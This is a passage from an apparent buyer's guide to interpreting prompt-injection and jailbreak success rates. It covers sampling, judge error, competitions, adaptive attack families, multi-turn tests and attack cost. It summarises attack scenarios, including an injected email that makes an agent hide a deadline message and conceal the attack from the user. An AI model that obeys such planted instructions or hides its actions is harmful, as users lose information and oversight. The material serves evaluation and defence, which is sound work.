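Advertising rules also give vendors a reason to stay vague. The law firm Kelley Drye's guide *Advertising and Marketing Standards* says that advertisers must be able to support every objective claim a reasonable consumer might take from an advertisement, including implied ones. This requirement mostly doesn't apply to praise that nobody could prove or disprove, so a cautious marketing department may prefer "industry-leading" to a number.

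### From praise to a testable claim

Suppose the company behind the furniture shop's chatbot advertises "industry-leading protection against prompt injection". The shop could ask the company to make the claim more specific, one step at a time. The product and figures here are invented.

1. The vendor names the outcome it rules out: "Prompt injection will not make our chatbot reveal a customer's address to a stranger." A leaked address would now count against the claim, but the vendor could reply that the leak came from an old version.
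2. It names the product and version: "ShopHelper 4.2, in its default settings, with order lookup and product reviews switched on." The vendor can no longer test a version without reviews and advertise the result for the one that reads them.
3. It describes the attacker: "Someone who can post a review, see how the chatbot responds and rewrite the review up to 50 times." An attacker who has stolen an employee's password is now outside the claim, and the shop can see that.
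4. It replaces "will not" with a rate: "In no more than 5 of 1,000 attempts." This sounds weaker than the slogan, but the vendor could plausibly have evidence for it.
5. It gives the date on which testing ended, so that the shop can ask what has changed since.

The finished claim might read:

> In tests that ended on 1 October 2026, attackers got ShopHelper 4.2 to reveal another customer's address in no more than 5 of 1,000 attempts. The attackers could post a product review and rewrite it up to 50 times. ShopHelper was in its default settings, with order lookup and reviews switched on.

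If another tester repeated this and got 60 successes out of 1,000, the vendor would have to explain the difference. The shop could also decide whether five leaked addresses in 1,000 attempts is tolerable, which it couldn't have done with the slogan. But the wording still doesn't specify whether 50 rewrites of one review count as one attempt or as 50, and the vendor could make the same test look much better or worse by choosing how to count them.

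## Attack success rate and when two rates can be compared

ShopHelper's vendor claimed no more than five successes in 1,000 attempts, or 0.5%. Suppose the attempts were 50 versions each of 20 reviews, and there were five successes, each from a different review. The vendor could then say just as accurately that 25% of the reviews got an address out of the chatbot. If a rival advertises 10%, the shop can't tell which product is safer until it knows what the rival counted.

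### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates go wrong for reasons like this. They start with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe only the patients in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they use the percentages to estimate survival in a much larger group. Similarly, if 10 of a tester's 200 attacks succeed, the 5% rate describes only those 200 attacks, but the buyer wants to know how often attacks of that kind succeed in general.

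To make "of that kind" precise, a tester has to specify the success criteria (what counts as a successful attack), the distribution of goals (what attackers want and how often they want each thing) and the conditions (what attackers know, what they can do and how many tries they get). Chouldechova and colleagues call this combination a probabilistic threat model. In the ShopHelper test, the only goal was another customer's address. A rival may have tested ten goals, including invented discount codes, and a chatbot that reliably protects addresses might still invent discount codes when asked.

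Two attack success rates can be compared only if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning the quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing. For example, it would make no sense to compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, meaning each rate must measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate. A margin of error addresses neither requirement, because it only accounts for chance variation in the sample.

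A tester who only wants to know whether an attack is possible can ignore all this, because a single success answers the question.

### One answer against the best of 392

The paper's main example of incoherence is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported that their own method succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an established one.

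The researchers took one answer from the model per forbidden request for the established method and 392 for their own, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single answer is harmful, while the 89% estimates roughly how often at least one answer in 392 is. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, an attacker with 392 answers would get at least one harmful one 98% of the time. A fairer test would have taken 392 answers per request for the established method too.

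Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, taking 49 answers to each under each of the 49 settings. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% under almost all settings. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the settings made the model's choice of words more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave others a small chance where they had practically none before, and that chance adds up over 49 tries.

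They also repeated 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues 50 times each, without a jailbreak. Llama 2 7B gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had tried 17 jailbreaks on that model, also with about 50 chances each. The best reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point difference means little. Still, a good part of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from having 50 tries.

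Researchers don't use the labels for these counts consistently. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one of several attacks achieves, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If ten attacks each achieve a different one of ten goals, the "Top-1" rate is 100% in the first sense and 10% in the second.

### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Measurement can fail even when two testers mean to estimate the same thing. Chu and colleagues intended their 160 requests to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time and judged that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not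 in two. Success rates of over 80% in this category are therefore weak evidence that the models were unsafe. A vendor could exploit the same weakness to make its model look safe by testing only requests so outrageous that any model would refuse them.

The judge is another source of error. In an example from the paper, half the attacks on each of two chatbots truly succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. The table shows the results for 1,000 attacks on each.

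| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that truly succeed | 500 | 500 |
| True successes that the judge recognises | 380 | 450 |
| Failures that the judge mistakes for successes | 80 | 150 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Chatbot B looks considerably worse only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two Claude models, the choice of judge similarly determined which one looked worse. A judge that followed fixed rules put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

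False alarms distort the reported rate even more when attacks rarely work. If five attacks in 1,000 truly succeed and the judge mistakes 1% of the failures for successes, the reported rate includes about ten false successes as well as the five real ones, so it triples. Tests of prompt injection have an advantage because ordinary code can check whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file, while whether an answer is harmful is more a matter of opinion. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each product and, where it matters, for each kind of attack, because using the same judge throughout isn't enough.

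### Attempts and submissions in the injection competition

Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition that shows how these choices affect a large and fairly careful test. They built 41 scenarios, each with a harmless task, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker had to get the agent to take. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as shopping or home-automation software, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer by mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker writes a marketing email meant to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

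In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. An agent that carried out the harmful action but told the user about it could therefore count as having resisted.

This strict definition lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases but met the other criteria in only about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. The most robust models, including Claude Opus 4.5, whose published rate is 0.5%, carried out the action in 1% to 3% of cases. A user whose deadline email has disappeared may care more about how often a model carries out the harmful action. By that measure, the gap between the two models is smaller than the 17-fold gap in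 their published rates.

Participants could read the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The organisers use attempts for their published rates, which seems right because a real attacker's failures also count. The 12.8% covers only attacks that participants thought promising after seeing the response. Participants may not have submitted every success, but with $40,000 in prizes on offer they probably left out few.

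Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37 scenarios that the organisers used for their final figures, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore 17 times as vulnerable per attempt but less than three times as vulnerable by number of scenarios.

Participants' effort was uneven. They could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers. They found no clear link between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that equally skilled people spent equal time on each model.

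The models didn't all face the same scenarios either. Three of them can't process images, so they weren't tested in the eight scenarios that involved operating a computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly in those, with an attack success rate of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% in the tool scenarios. It would still have ranked last without them, but by a smaller margin.

The organisers later ran the same 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, leaving out only the computer scenarios for models that couldn't process images. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer last, behind Nova 1 Premier at 51% and Qwen3 VL 235B at 53%. Running the same attacks on every model removes most of the differences in effort. But every attack had already worked on at least one of these models, so the rates are much higher than those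 in the competition and can't be compared with them.

None of these figures predicts how often attacks on a real product will succeed. The attackers knew more than real attackers usually do, so the organisers treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

### Repeated attempts

When the organisers reran successful attacks against the same model, many failed. Success depends partly on chance, so an attacker can succeed by repeating an attack that failed.

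If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 0.5% per attempt, that chance is 5% after ten attempts, 39% after 100 and 63% after 200, so someone who can post 100 reviews would have a fair chance against a chatbot that looks almost immune.

Actual tests usually give lower figures than the formula. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report published with the model, describes attacks on the model while it operated a computer. The model had extended thinking on, meaning it reasoned at length before acting, and had no added safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios. Under the formula, they would have reached that level after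 about eight attempts, and the chance of failing 200 times in a row would have been roughly one in 100 million billion.

The table compares the formula with this result and similar ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last five rows are from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Reported |
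| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
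| Claude Opus 5, writing code | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula fails mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. All the 200-attempt figures in the computer test for Opus 4.6 are multiples of one-fourteenth, and Anthropic later described a similar test with 14 cases, so 78.6% is presumably 11 out of 14. Suppose attacks had no chance in three scenarios and about a 23% chance per attempt in the other 11. The average success rate per attempt would be 17.8%, and after 200 attempts the attackers would have succeeded in those 11 scenarios and failed in the other three. The formula assumes that every scenario has the average success rate, which may not have been true of any of them.

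A rate per attempt doesn't show how many scenarios are vulnerable, as the last two rows illustrate. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded almost equally often in both tests. When it operated a computer, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. When it wrote code, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. A buyer could fix or remove one bad scenario more easily than deal with a weakness that appears in a third of them.

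If attempts within each scenario are independent, applying the formula to the average success rate gives an upper limit on the average chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed that limit, because the attempts are no longer independent. Buyers should therefore treat the formula as a rough warning about repeated attempts and ask for the success rate measured at several numbers of attempts.

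Which model looks better can also depend on the number of attempts. In the computer test, a single attempt succeeded 28.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.6. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios against each model. Opus 4.6 would have slowed an attacker down, but it wouldn't have protected more scenarios from a persistent one.

### Comparing developers' disclosures

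Buyers mostly see such figures in documents that developers write about their own models. The technology news site VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by spring 2026:

| Developer | What it tested | Attacks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments, before safeguards | Professional attackers, ten attempts per environment | 31.5% of attempts succeeded |
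| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 with connectors | Attacks that OpenAI already knew | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google | No published test for Gemini 3 | None published | A claim of stronger resistance, without a number |
| Meta | LlamaFirewall, protective software placed around a model | AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks | Success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% |

These results can't be put on one scale because the tests had different goals and conditions. OpenAI tested connectors with attacks it had seen before, whereas Anthropic paid skilled people to attack a browser. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that failed, 3.7% succeeded against GPT-5.5. The rate for Opus 4.8 is more than eight times as high, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is eight times as safe. Meta's 1.75% mainly measures how much its protective software helps on a public benchmark, not how Meta's models would do in a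 browser.

The conversion is more useful for comparing OpenAI's own results. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4-thinking to 3.7% for the newer model, though the change sounds trivial when reported as a drop in score from 0.998 to 0.963. A buyer could reasonably ask OpenAI about the increase, provided the company ran the same test both times.

The lack of a published rate from Google doesn't show that Gemini 3 is weak. VentureBeat reasonably advises buyers to treat any part of a product as untested if the vendor hasn't published a rate for it. It also notes that Anthropic published the highest prompt injection figures that spring, and it calls the 31.5% the only solid figure in the comparison. A ranking based on published rates alone would put developers that test hard and publish everything last.

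Even one developer's results can be hard to compare over time. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported that 0.29% of attack attempts in a browser succeeded without safeguards, with extended thinking on. A few months later the figure for Opus 4.8 was 31.5%, about a hundred times as high, but Anthropic had changed the test. The earlier test had 389 scenarios with automatically generated attacks and counted only the attacks the model saw. For the later one, Anthropic used attacks by professionals and chose environments in which the model always saw them. The two figures therefore don't show whether Opus 4.8 was better or worse than Opus 4.6.

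A published rate can also change when the model doesn't. The Decoder reported that 63% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded within 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gives 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts, probably on the same benchmark. Anthropic explains that it had corrected grading errors with Gray Swan. It had also stopped reporting attacks by malicious users and counted only indirect injections. It is unclear how much of the drop came from better grading and how much from the narrower set of goals.

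The newer Gray Swan benchmark, which Anthropic used in the Opus 5 card, comes closer to a fair comparison between developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models, and it compares models at the same numbers of attempts. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some, so the difference in testing, if anything, helped the rivals.

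Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because participants in the competition that produced the attacks had been able to practise on it. After the earlier competition, Dziemian and colleagues also gave participating developers the attack data on their own models so that they could improve them. A developer that made good use of this data might do better on this style of attack than on an unfamiliar one. Anthropic also published the comparison, in which its own model came first. Still, it is hard to attribute a tenfold gap to these factors alone, so the result is decent evidence that Opus 5 resists attacks of this kind better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

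The exact ratio is less certain because it depends on the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5 within 15 attempts and about 15 times as vulnerable on a single attempt, where the attack success rates were 3.1% and 0.2%.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also contains many other figures, so a salesperson could truthfully quote 0% (browser attacks with the strongest safeguards on), 0.2%, 0.54%, 3.70% or 32.5%, depending on the test and the unit. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the 0% figure. Someone who wants the model to write code would learn more from the 32.5%, the share of coding scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards.

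OpenAI claims that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". Although Astra and Opus 5 both appear to improve on Sol, this doesn't show how they compare with each other, because OpenAI's claim is about jailbreaks and Sol's 20.0% is for indirect prompt injections. Astra could be much better than Sol at refusing forbidden requests but no better at ignoring instructions planted in someone's email.

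## How strong the attacker in the test was

Two testers can agree on the goal, the unit of counting and the judge, and still report very different rates for the same chatbot because one of them attacked it harder. An attacker's strength has at least six parts:

| Part | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the defence | Doesn't know the product has a filter | Has read the filter's documentation and code |
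| Access | Sees only the chatbot's answers | Can also read the model's internal parameters |
| Number of tries | One | Hundreds or thousands |
| Computing budget | A laptop for an evening | A cluster of specialised chips for weeks |
| Human skill | A novice who copies attacks from the internet | An expert who breaks chatbots for a living |
| Freedom to revise | Sends a fixed list of attacks | Rewrites each attack after seeing it fail |

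An attacker can be strong in one respect and weak in another. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants could revise their attacks as often as they liked, but they didn't know which model they were attacking.

Static and adaptive tests differ in whether the attacker can revise the attack. In a static test, the tester prepares a fixed set of attacks in advance. This is cheap, easy to repeat and fair in the sense that every product faces the same attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack based on the defence and its responses, as a real attacker would after a refusal.

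### Why testers assume the attacker knows the design

Security specialists normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. If a cipher is safe only while its design stays secret, one captured machine or one clerk who reveals the design makes it unsafe, and an army can't replace its ciphers quickly. It can change a key much more easily, so the key should be the only secret. A test that follows this principle measures how well a defence works without relying on the company to keep its design secret.

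The assumption suits chatbots because researchers publish many of the defences, vendors describe their safeguards in marketing material, and chatbots sometimes reveal their own instructions, as Bing Chat did to Kevin Liu.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped one defence, called MELON. It runs the model a second time on a different task, which the attacker supposedly doesn't know about, and checks whether the model tries to take the same actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full information about its design. Secrecy therefore stopped about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is some protection but a weak basis for a security claim.

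### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

MELON was one of 12 defences in that study, which Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations presented at USENIX Security 2026. The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with methods they had adapted to it, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

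Of the 12 defences, three changed the text of the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four used filters to screen text for attacks, and two relied on something hidden from the attacker.

There were also four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes in wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its attacks come closer to success.
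- Search-based attacks generate many variants, keep the most promising and vary those again.
- In human red-teaming, people try to break the defence by hand, as the 500-odd participants in the online competition did.

All four attack families repeat the same basic loop of trying something, seeing how well it worked and revising it. The researchers used the family they thought most likely to work against each defence.

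Two of the prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. When the researchers ran the fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, as few as 1% succeeded. Their search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. The search-based attack raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues think that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect well against new ones. Image recognition researchers found the same thing years ago. They got better results by generating new attacks throughout training, but this protected only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

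The search-based attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The test favored the attacker somewhat, because the attacking program received the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider normally wouldn't see. But the human participants, who had only limited feedback, also got hundreds of attacks past the filters.

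On a selected subset of cases, the search-based attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human figure is for the whole group, and a case counted as broken if any one participant succeeded, so it doesn't mean a typical participant was better than the program. But a purely automated test would have missed weaknesses that people found.

The paper warns that its results are not necessarily comparable across defences, because the researchers mostly tested each defence the way its inventors had. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't show that it is better than MetaSecAlign. The before-and-after pairs are more informative, because within each pair the attacker changes while the defence and benchmark stay the same.

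Nasr and colleagues still see some practical value in filters, because they are easy to install and they block unsophisticated attackers. A vendor who advertises a filter based on a static benchmark may be describing that protection accurately, but a buyer could easily assume that the filter also stops stronger attackers.

### Static and adaptive tests in one disclosure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains both kinds of jailbreak test. For the static test, OpenAI collected attacks that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra did better than those earlier models, but OpenAI notes that this was expected because the attacks were aimed at the earlier models. The size of Astra's lead is therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist attacks aimed at Astra.

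In the adaptive test, attackers could probe the model over several turns and adjust to its answers. OpenAI counted the model as passing only if it resisted every attempt, for example all ten when attackers were allowed ten. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

A model tends to do better against attackers it has trained on, so OpenAI kept the attackers in the adaptive test out of Astra's training. In the static test, half of the attacks came from an attacker that Astra had not trained on.

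Astra's results on prompt injection call for more caution. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, the share of attacks that succeeded fell sharply, from 3.77% to 0.21%, so OpenAI claims progress on injections as well as jailbreaks. But the attacker in that test was GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI also uses to train the model. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target for defences, because a model can learn to beat one attacker and remain weak against others.

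### One message or a whole conversation

Many tests are single-turn, meaning the attacker sends only one prompt, the model answers and the judge scores the answer. In a multi-turn test, the attacker can continue the conversation, for instance by rephrasing a refused request or approaching the forbidden subject gradually.

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) ran both kinds of test on 15 models. They used 30,090 single-turn prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Most of these attacks came from the user's side of the conversation, so this report classes them as jailbreaks or direct injections. The table shows some of the attack success rates.

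| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

In the single-turn test, attacks succeeded almost equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but in the multi-turn test they succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite had one of the worst single-turn rates but the best multi-turn rate of all 15 models.

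All three Nova models did better on the multi-turn test than on the single-turn test, by 26 to 35 percentage points. No model should have done much better if the multi-turn test differed only in having a stronger attacker. The most likely explanation is that the tests differed in other ways, such as in what the attackers asked for. Cisco's researchers had filled the single-turn set partly with prompts that already had high success rates. Their data supports their conclusion that single-turn results don't predict multi-turn results, but the ninefold increase for GPT-5.4 doesn't isolate what an attacker gains by continuing the conversation.

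The success rates are per attack, and there were almost five attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded was probably higher.

The comparison between the two Grok rows is cleaner because the model and the test were the same. Reasoning is a setting that makes the model work through a problem before it answers, and the multi-turn rate was 44.83 percentage points lower with it on. A company that builds a chatbot on this model might turn reasoning off to save money or time, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

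Conley and Chang tested base models, without the instructions, filters and other safeguards of a finished product. They also relied on existing judgements of which attacks had succeeded, without rechecking them. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when buyers conclude that models can't protect themselves. According to SC Media, Cisco concluded that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", to measures like runtime guardrails and monitoring. This may well be good advice, but the study didn't test any of those measures, and Nasr and colleagues found that filters outside the model also fail against a determined attacker.

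### Revising an attack and merely repeating it

An experiment that changes only the number of rounds gives a better idea of how much persistence helps an attacker. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark on the programme of the machine learning conference ICML, used this design with AI models as attackers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models in 21 scenarios, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered everything that had happened. The defending model started afresh each time, as a chatbot does when someone opens a new chat.

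In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and succeeded 1.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.) The rates were still rising when the contests stopped, so these attackers had not reached their limit by round 15.

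An attacker with 15 tries will do better than one with a single try, even without learning anything, as the formula for repeated attempts shows. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra tries, Jain and colleagues used three scenarios in which some attackers had a record of their earlier tries and the model's answers, and others had no record. Both groups had up to 15 tries per contest. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. The test covered few contests and scenarios, but it is quite strong evidence that attackers in these scenarios succeeded by learning rather than by luck.

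Remembering earlier rounds also helps the defender. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against models that started afresh each round, but only 17 of 54 when the model could see the earlier rounds. A model that has just refused three suspicious requests presumably has more reason to refuse a fourth. An attacker can usually remove this advantage by opening a new chat. A "multi-turn" test may mean one long conversation or a series of new ones, and the series may be harder for the model to resist.

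Jain and colleagues also recorded the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. The replayed messages worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally defeated, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. A static test often consists of attacks collected from other models, so a low success rate may show only that the attacks were made for those models.

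A defence can also do well in an adaptive test. In six scenarios, adding one paragraph to the model's instructions that told it which part of its input to trust when two parts conflict cut successful attacks from 110 in 270 contests to 70. It cut them to zero in two scenarios and made no difference in another. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the prompting defences they tested, but their attackers used far more computing power than 15 rounds with a chatbot require. The same kind of safeguard may slow a moderately persistent attacker but do almost nothing against a very persistent one.

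AI attackers sometimes refuse to attack. Jain and colleagues therefore regard their benchmark as a supplement to human testing.

### Expert time

Success rates can be hard to interpret when nearly every defence eventually fails. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a system's safeguards that works for many different forbidden requests.

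The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts tried to get each system to answer questions about biological misuse, a topic companies guard especially carefully. The older system took ten minutes to break because a publicly known attack worked on it. The newer one took over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and the experts had to develop their own attack. Both systems failed, as has every system the institute has tested, so a report that gave only the final outcome would have shown no progress.

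Such a figure applies only to the kind of request tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Xander Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Resistance also varies a lot between different companies' systems. The institute found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, and it saw little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

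The most recent figure comes from a New York Times article of May 2026, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Davies and his team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT at the time to provide hacking tips. This can't be compared with the seven hours in the earlier report, because one figure concerns hacking and the other biology, and six hours of a team's time may be considerably more than six hours of one person's.

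Expert time has other weaknesses as a measure. It depends on who the experts are, whether they have attacked a similar system before, and whether they happen to find a good idea early. With only one or two systems in each comparison, the difference between ten minutes and seven hours is meaningful, but the difference between five hours and seven probably isn't. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack, but it doesn't estimate how much longer.

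Testers can also report how much computing power they used. OpenAI says its automatic search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalent hours on one widely used type of chip. A single chip of that type would need about 80 years to do the same work. Few attackers could match that, but the total doesn't show how quickly the search found its first jailbreak, which is what an attacker would want to know.

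### Whether a defence can be broken and what it costs

The furniture shop's chatbot probably won't be attacked by 500 people or a rented cluster of chips. That doesn't count against the study by Nasr and colleagues, who say they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can be secure in practice because breaking it takes too much computing. Breaking a good modern cipher, for example, would take more than anyone has. But they don't think a defence deserves the same trust if a cluster of chips can break it in 24 hours.

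Whether a defence *can* be broken matters to a buyer when a vendor says that an attack is impossible, or when a single successful attack would be disastrous. It also matters to whoever decides how much access the chatbot gets.

Usually, though, it is more useful for a buyer to compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker would gain. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, the two attacks in the institute's comparison would have cost about $17 and $700. Only the $17 attack would be worth making for a $200 discount on a sofa. But $700 wouldn't deter someone seeking help with a biological weapon, and judging by that figure, the only real protection is the need for rare skills.

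This calculation changes if the attack can be reused. An attacker who spends $700 and then obtains 100 discounts has paid $7 for each. If he publishes his method, others can use it for almost nothing until the vendor fixes the problem. The ten-minute jailbreak took so little time because someone else had already done the work. A buyer should therefore ask how much the first success cost, how easily others could copy it and how fast the vendor responds.

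I think testing with weaker, more realistic attackers is a mistake in most cases, because when a weak attacker fails, the buyer learns very little about what a better one would need. A strong attacker who records time, tries and computing can show both whether an attack can succeed and how much effort it takes. If he needed 40 tries and two days, the buyer can judge whether anyone would bother. Unfortunately, testers often publish the success rate and leave out the effort.

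Even a good estimate of an attack's cost can go out of date quickly, because AI is making skilled attacks cheaper. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute spent five months building. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra, running without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run cost about $50. The test involved breaking into a network, so it doesn't give a price for jailbreaking a chatbot. But if attacks on chatbots become cheaper in the same way, a safeguard that once took an expert a full working day to defeat could become cheap to defeat without any change in the safeguard itself.

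## What a result of zero shows

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a test in which no attack succeeded against Claude Code, an assistant for programmers that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before acting. In Auto Mode, now the default on most plans, a classifier approves or blocks each action, and a second safeguard scans what Claude Code reads for planted instructions.

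Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode against indirect prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it had not shown to Anthropic and tried each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. The attacks also failed every time against two other Claude models.

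Inferring that a product is secure because no attack succeeded depends on several assumptions. The testers must have made enough attempts, and those attempts must have been independent of one another. The attacks must resemble those that real attackers will use, and the judge must have missed no successful attacks. The product must also not have changed since the test.

### How high the rate could still be

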